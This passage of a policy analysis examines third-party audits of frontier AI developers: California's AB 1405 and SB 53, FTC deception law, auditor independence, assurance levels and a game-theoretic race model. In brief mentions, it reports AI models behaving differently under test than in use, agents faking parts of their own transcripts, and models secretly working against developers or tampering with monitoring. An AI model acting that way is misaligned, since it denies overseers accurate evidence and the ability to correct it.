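With these figures, the developer would buy an audit under the draft but not under the final law. But the draft would also have removed most of the developer's financial reason to prevent harm beyond what certification required. A certificate would in effect have replaced the courts' check on the developer, which is dangerous if the certifier is lenient. The final law keeps that check but gives developers less reason to volunteer for audits. A California State Assembly analysis describes another version with a separate "advanced safety standard" for systems that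 substantially exceeded minimum requirements, which could have rewarded developers for doing more than they needed to pass.

An audit may also hurt a developer in court. AB 1405 requires the report to list deficiencies and, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address them. A plaintiff who obtained the report could use it to show that the developer knew about a fault and didn't fix it. Careless developers would therefore gain less from an audit than careful ones, which is necessary for an audit to be a useful signal. This would be an improvement on inspection relief, which tends to benefit firms most when they have something to hide. But audits would have this effect only if auditors report the faults they find.

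California doesn't require audits, so a voluntary commitment can't weaken an existing duty. Developers choose whether to be audited, and the main question is whether these optional audits make a compulsory audit law less likely. So far they don't seem to have satisfied Newsom. Nine days after signing the laws, he issued an order that sped up their introduction. In it he asked for recommendations by 16 November on having independent organisations verify developers' safety frameworks and work inside their laboratories, according to Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' analyses. The optional scheme could also supply auditors for a later compulsory one.

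### Who may audit an AI developer

AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 and sets rules for their independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor may accept reasonable payment from the developer but may have no other interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It may not assess a system or control it helped design, a problem Desai identified in the White House accord. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a responsible role at the developer in the matter being audited.

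The rule on moving from the auditor to the developer is weaker. Earlier drafts would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. A member of the audit team could therefore join the developer a week after signing off. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions.

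A long waiting period would shrink an already small supply of auditors. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify under the Illinois rules at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers too little about auditing. Virginia has so far only asked a legislative commission to study licensing AI auditors and recommend a law, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

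SB 813 and the Illinois law both forbid payment that depends on the audit's result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but developers still choose and pay their auditors, and an auditor who wants next year's contract may be lenient. The reform in Gujarat went further, because plants neither chose nor paid their auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. It could at least check some of the auditors' work.

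AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years and to state in their reports what they couldn't examine. It also lets the public report misconduct and protects an auditor's employees from retaliation if they do so. The auditor gives the report to the developer, but AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it.

The rules also cover only audits of the controls and processes a developer needs in order to comply with state law. They probably wouldn't cover an investigation such as METR's at OpenAI, although that investigation raised a question about independence that a registry might usefully settle. METR analysed the incident with free access to an OpenAI model from the same family as those that took part in the attack, according to an article reproduced on the California State Senate's page *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Free access isn't a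 fee, but an investigator who relies on the company's tools may be less able to notice their faults.

### SB 53 and promises without an audit

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes a developer's framework enforceable without requiring a third-party audit. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents, in most cases within 15 days.

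A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins calls this a self-described policy commitment rather than an audit mandate. But the developer must comply with its framework, so a promise of outside assessment is binding for as long as the framework includes it. If the companies that signed the White House accord wrote their promises to use external auditors into their frameworks, California could enforce them. A developer can avoid being bound by leaving the promise out, or by removing it later and publishing its reasons.

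This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its recommendations on "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend it as an answer to a dilemma in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act before they understand the risks, but the public may be harmed if they wait. SB 53 lets developers, which have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards, and requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. The law also requires a state department to recommend updates every year, according to Lawfare.

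This is a good argument for not fixing technical details in law too early, but a weaker one for doing without auditors, because unchecked disclosures can mislead legislators. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, quotes the California report's own view that "transparency alone is insufficient". It warns that without robust third-party verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

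The basic inspection model supports that warning. If only an employee or an accident would reveal a broken promise, a developer has little reason to keep an expensive one. SB 53 makes an audit more valuable because evidence of a broken promise now has legal consequences. The law replaces an audit only for failures that someone would discover without one.

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" but say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government hears about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as an open question. If the state accepts vague frameworks, even a good auditor will have little to verify.

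The report's list of contributors illustrates how hard it may be to keep verification independent. Since working on the report, one writer has moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the California Office of Emergency Services. Such moves spread expertise, but they also mean that auditors, regulators and developers may often be former or future colleagues.

### Deceptive promises and the Federal Trade Commission

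The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims by most kinds of business. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their decisions. A company that falsely says it tests every model for dangerous abilities could therefore break federal law, even though no federal law requires the tests.

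Deception law is better suited to specific safety promises, such as never releasing a model without a particular test, than to a promise to take safety seriously, which is probably too vague to be false. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot for the way its developer protects model weights. The law can also discourage companies from making promises, because a company that says nothing about its safety tests is harder to accuse of lying about them. SB 53 limits this problem for large developers by requiring them to publish a framework.

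The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order, which can include audits, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. The settlement required an independent assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

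Those assessments didn't prevent the next failure. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. The audits were compulsory, but Facebook paid for them, and the assessors relied heavily on what its management told them.

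On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios described the inquiry as being about AI safety. The investigation isn't evidence that any of them deceived anyone. But the FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents, so it may be able to compare their public promises with their records, which outsiders normally can't do. If it found that a developer had misled the public by breaking a promise, it could seek an order requiring regular outside assessments. The developer would then face more auditing than if it had never made the promise.

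## Where frontier AI differs from other industries

Most of the evidence on whether commitments replace or reinforce audits comes from factories. Researchers could measure smoke or count violations, and inspectors who skipped one plant had hundreds of others to visit. Frontier AI lacks some of these conditions, which affects how many of these findings apply to it.

### Measuring rare harm

Studies of voluntary programmes tracked toxic releases, airborne particles and unsafe workplaces, which change enough from year to year to show whether a programme works. The catastrophes that frontier AI frameworks address should be so rare that most years have none. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. The careless developer still has a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years, compared with 99% for the careful developer.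 A regulator who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careless or careful would, after ten years without a catastrophe, still put the chance that it was careless at 48%.

A clean record was what made inspection relief safest in the older studies. For catastrophic risk, it shows very little.

Smaller incidents may be more informative. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a high count could mean that a developer is careless, or that it finds more incidents because it searches its logs more thoroughly.

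Tests of AI models produce numbers too, but they measure abilities rather than harm. The Frontier Model Forum wants outside reviewers to ask whether a test about pathogens measures the ability to make a biological weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology.

### Standards and models that keep changing

AI developers can revise their own frameworks several times a year, while a factory's emissions limit may stay the same for years. AI also lacks technical standards for testing dangerous abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this makes different assessors' results hard to compare. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it matters, but Brundage and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed how much an AI model must change before it needs a new audit.

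Developers and customers can also make a model more capable after its training ends by giving it more computing power for each question or by connecting it to tools and memory (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). An ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that generates many answers and combines them. A developer could in principle use the second design to stay below the threshold in Illinois's audit law.

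### Too few firms to shift inspections between

In Mexico, certification seems to have helped mainly by letting inspectors spend more time at uncertified plants. Six companies signed the White House accord, including most of the leading American developers. If nearly every firm makes the same commitment, a regulator has few uncommitted firms to shift inspections to. The regulator could still shift attention within a company, from models that are far from dangerous to models that may be close to dangerous.

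The small number of developers also makes it harder for auditors to be independent. According to Brundage and colleagues, rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. An auditor paid equally by the six signatories, with no other clients, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Work for other industries would lower that share, but consulting for the same developers would create a further conflict of interest.

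### Penalties smaller than the harm

A catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points. The measure saves society an average of $100 million a year. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose only $20 billion, even if it is liable for the full loss. The measure saves the developer an average of just $20 million a year, so the developer has no financial reason to adopt it. The largest penalty under the Illinois audit law is only $3 million.

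Insurers sometimes fill this gap by requiring safety checks before they offer cover. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether because the risks are new, potentially catastrophic and hard to estimate. Brundage and colleagues think audits could supply the data insurers need.

Shareholders might also push for audits. The Korea Times opinion piece *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) argues that by selling shares to the public, Anthropic would gain investors who care about its safety record. It suggests rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires many American public companies to have outside auditors verify their financial controls. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so they too would bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe.

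### How severe harm limits relief

When the possible loss is large enough, an audit can be worth buying even after a commitment has removed most of the risk. In a hypothetical case, a developer without a commitment has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A commitment that cuts the chance to 0.1% reduces the expected loss to $100 million a year. An audit that removes a tenth of the remaining risk is then worth up to $10 million a year.

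| | Possible loss of $10 million | Possible loss of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the audit before the commitment | $10,000 | $100 million |
| Value of the audit after the commitment | $1,000 | $10 million |

The commitment makes the audit 90% less valuable in both columns, so commitments and audits are substitutes. At the firm that could cause a $10 million loss, the remaining benefit might not cover the auditor's travel costs, and an exemption makes sense. At the AI developer, the audit would still be worth $10 million.

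Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a limited AI audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, a more thorough one $1 million or more, and the deepest kinds several million dollars a year. Nobody has shown that an AI audit removes a tenth of the remaining risk, but a $1 million audit would pay for itself by removing only 1%. These estimates may leave out the developer's staff time and the cost of any release delay, which could be much larger.

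The example also assumes that the developer keeps its commitment. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, which would leave the risk at 1%, the average chance of the loss is 0.19%. The audit is then worth up to $19 million, nearly twice as much as if the developer were certain to keep its commitment.

### What auditors know

Engineers in Gujarat knew how to measure smoke, but Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that nobody has set a standard for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. He also said auditors need access to people more than documents, because a million documents can be as useless as none.

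Placing auditors inside a company gives them that access but may make them less independent. Chiodo worries that they will make friends with staff and find it harder to criticise the company. Under the plan that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September 2026, evaluators would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects decisions about which reason applied to be political and commercial.

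AI models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than it is for most products.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. They assessed feasibility in January 2026.

| Level | What auditors get | What they could find | What they could still miss | When feasible |
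|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Typically a few weeks of testing through an external interface, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice, and anything the company hides | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months of access to test logs, safety documents, decision records and staff | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results and broken rules in the areas they sample | Problems elsewhere and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
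| 3, high | Years of full access to models, decisions and safety-related messages | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

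The dates for the top two levels assume that large investments start soon, and Brundage and colleagues call both dates uncertain. They think Level 4, which resembles the verification of arms control treaties, may eventually be necessary for a US-China agreement.

For a voluntary commitment, the step from level 1 to level 2 probably matters most. A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But she takes on trust most of what the company says about its own conduct, so she can't tell whether it keeps its promises. At level 2 she could repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that it followed its own rules for a particular release.

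Some recent access goes beyond level 1. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to resources that its own researchers use, including saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. According to ITPro, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The four organisations have deep access, but only for narrow tasks, none of which is to check whether OpenAI follows its own framework.

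### When developers find outside assessment useful

The Frontier Model Forum takes the narrower view that outside assessment complements a developer's internal safety work but doesn't replace it. In its 2025 report, the Forum says outside assessment is most valuable when a model is approaching or has reached a dangerous level of ability, when the developer is using a new kind of safeguard, or when testing requires specialised or classified knowledge. For a model far from any such level, it says a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough.

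The Forum's proposal is a sensible way to use a small number of experts. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, recommend at least a level 1 audit for frontier AI in general, and want auditors to examine the whole company, including AI systems it uses only internally. The two proposals differ somewhat in scope, because the Forum's report deals with testing models and excludes broader auditing and legal compliance.

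The Forum's approach depends on the developer knowing which models are near a threshold. Suppose the developer's internal tests have a 20% chance of missing a model that has crossed one. If outsiders see only the models that those tests flag, they can't correct any of the misses. If they test every model, with an independent 20% chance of a miss, only 4% of the models that have crossed a threshold will get past both tests. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because outsiders who use similar methods will make some of the same mistakes. A cheap outside test of every new model, with deeper checks for those near a threshold, would keep much of the saving from examining only flagged models.

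### A development race with commitments

Competition can make a commitment hard to keep even when auditors are competent. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this with an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy strategies that have earned other developers higher payoffs.

Two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which take money and time, or skip them and move faster. A developer that skips them risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. In this example, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and gives it a 50% chance of disaster. The prize is worth 100 per round to a developer that takes precautions and wins alone. The table leaves out the small costs and gains during the race.

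| Average winnings per round | The other takes precautions | The other skips them |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
| A developer that skips them | 75 | 37.5 |

If one developer skips precautions while its rival takes them, it wins the whole prize, worth 100, 1.5 times as fast but loses it half the time, so its expected payoff is 75. Each developer does better by skipping precautions whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both took precautions than if both skipped them.

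This conflict arises only at medium levels of risk. If *s* is the relative speed of a developer that skips precautions, the chance of disaster has to be between

1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*)

When *s* is 1.5, the range is 33% to 78%. Above it, precautions tend to spread even without penalties. Below it, the developers together earn more by taking the risk.

Han and colleagues first considered punishing every developer that skips precautions. When punishment was effective and put little burden on the punisher, it also discouraged risks that were worth taking in their model. Unsafe development remained common in much of the medium-risk range when the burden on the punisher was heavy. A regulator could avoid both errors if it knew the risk in advance, but it usually doesn't with a new technology.

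In the next version of the model, developers can agree to take precautions, and only those that agree and then break their word are penalised. Refusing to commit doesn't give a developer a head start over those willing to commit, because they take precautions only when their rival has also committed. In the example, two developers that keep an agreement earn 50 each, while a developer that refuses earns 37.5. Commitments backed by penalties led to more safety at medium risk and didn't suppress risk-taking where it was preferable in the model. The results were similar whether the other developer or an outside institution imposed the penalty.

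The penalty works only if imposing it doesn't slow the careful developer too much. In the model, the penalty slows a cheat from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5. The careful developer still wins if imposing the penalty slows it from 1 to 0.7, but loses if doing so brings it to a stop. Han and colleagues found that inefficient punishment did allow cheats to survive. An outside regulator would avoid this problem because it isn't in the race.

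However, someone must detect a breach, and the model leaves this out. Suppose a cheat in the example earns nothing if caught early and 75 otherwise. Cheating then earns more on average than the 50 from honesty unless the chance of detection is at least one third. Audits could make detection that likely, so the model is better evidence for combining commitments with audits than for replacing audits with commitments.

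The model also counts only the developers' own winnings. If the harm to outsiders from a disaster were nine times the value of the prize, skipping precautions would become worse for society once the chance of disaster passed about 3%, rather than 33%. A policy that doesn't penalize firms for refusing to commit is therefore much harder to defend when those firms could cause a catastrophe.

### The case for power to block a release

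Some advocates of stricter regulation also assume that developers are racing each other, but conclude that voluntary frameworks will collapse. A developer may see that its next model is riskier and still release it, because waiting would let competitors get ahead. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. These advocates argue that checking whether developers keep their promises isn't enough, because a developer could comply with every disclosure rule and still release a model that its own safety staff considered dangerous. They want the government to set a safety standard, independent auditors to check each major model against it before release, and a regulator to have the power to block any model that fails.

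Both arguments imply that promises without penalties will fail. They differ over whether firms may refuse to commit and when the state should act. Han and colleagues' penalty comes after a breach, so a block imposed before any harm occurs has a clear advantage when no penalty could match the loss.

But the regulator needs good evidence to use this power well. Suppose that delaying a model costs $500 million and that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.5 percentage points. Current methods probably can't measure such small differences, so the regulator would have to apply a simpler test, such as whether attackers could get past the safeguards. That test would stop some safe models and let some dangerous ones through.

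The power also depends on staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline, so the evaluation would constrain developers only if CAISI could keep up with them. If CAISI had no deadline and could block models, a staff shortage could instead hold up safe models for months.

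Blocking a release may come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that thieves could steal a trained model even if its developer never releases it. The July 2026 break-ins happened during tests. To prevent such harm, a regulator would need power over training, security and internal use as well as releases.

An auditor paid by the developer would be a poor choice to hold the power to reject a model, because a rejection could cost the client far more than an unfavourable report does now. It would be safer for auditors to report their findings and for a public agency to decide. But someone does need to act on the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't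 change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Tam's *United States* reports that several bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but that none has become law.

### What makes frontier AI easier to audit

Auditing every frontier AI developer is affordable because there are so few of them. Level 2 audits of the six companies that signed the accord would cost about $6 million at $1 million each, or $30 million at $5 million each. A shortage of experts is therefore more likely than a shortage of money to force a regulator to choose which companies to audit.

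Developers also keep detailed digital records. An auditor can repeat an old test if the developer has saved that version of the model, whereas an engineer can't go back and measure past smoke emissions. The repeated test may give somewhat different results, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use, and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products. These methods work only if the company running the model cooperates, and Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that was running the model itself. Records can also be false, as METR's investigators found when agents faked parts of their own transcripts.

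Some leading developers say they want outside checks. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed a plan for mandatory third-party safety reviews. Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access as employees. It also plans to spend at least $1 billion over five years on a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to expand capacity for independent assessments. Accenture will contribute another $1 billion.

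This support should make access easier to negotiate and an audit law easier to pass, though funding from developers raises the same conflict of interest as fees. Broadband Breakfast also reports that a paper Bogen co-wrote warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors. The paper noted that industry proposals focus mostly on catastrophes, so audits designed around them could miss harm to civil rights.

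### Whether these differences favour replacing or reinforcing audits

The earlier formula for promises that a firm may or may not keep gives a way to sort these differences. A bigger promise justifies less auditing only if the firm's chance of keeping it without an audit is above *b*/(*b* + *q*), where *b* reflects how well audits enforce promises and *q* reflects how well they catch the harm that remains despite the firm's real effort.

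| Feature of frontier AI | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders rarely see a broken promise | Reinforcing audits | A developer has less reason to keep its promise without an audit |
| Penalties are smaller than the harm | Reinforcing audits | The developer bears only part of the cost of carelessness |
| There are few technical standards | Reinforcing audits | The developer's framework gives auditors something specific to check |
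| Digital records are detailed | Reinforcing audits | Auditors can check promises more reliably, which raises *b* |
| Developers could lose valuable reputations | Replacing audits | A developer has more reason to be careful without an audit |
| Experts are scarce | Replacing audits | Skipping a well-run check leaves experts free to examine another model |
| The possible harm is severe | Either | Audits become more valuable whether or not the developer keeps its promise |
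| There are few firms | Either | A regulator can audit all of them, but has few others to inspect if it exempts some |
| Auditors' knowledge is limited | Either | It lowers both *b* and *q* |

The effect of auditors' limited knowledge depends on what they are worst at. Level 1 auditors are better at testing models than at checking conduct, so in an invented example *q* might be 0.3 for testing and *b* might be 0.1 for conduct. A regulator should then audit less when a developer makes a bigger promise if it thinks the chance that the developer will keep the promise without an audit is above 25%. If level 2 access raises *b* to 0.5 and leaves *q* unchanged, that threshold rises to about 63%. A regulator who puts the chance at 50% should therefore respond to a bigger promise by auditing less if auditors have level 1 access, but more if they have level 2 access.
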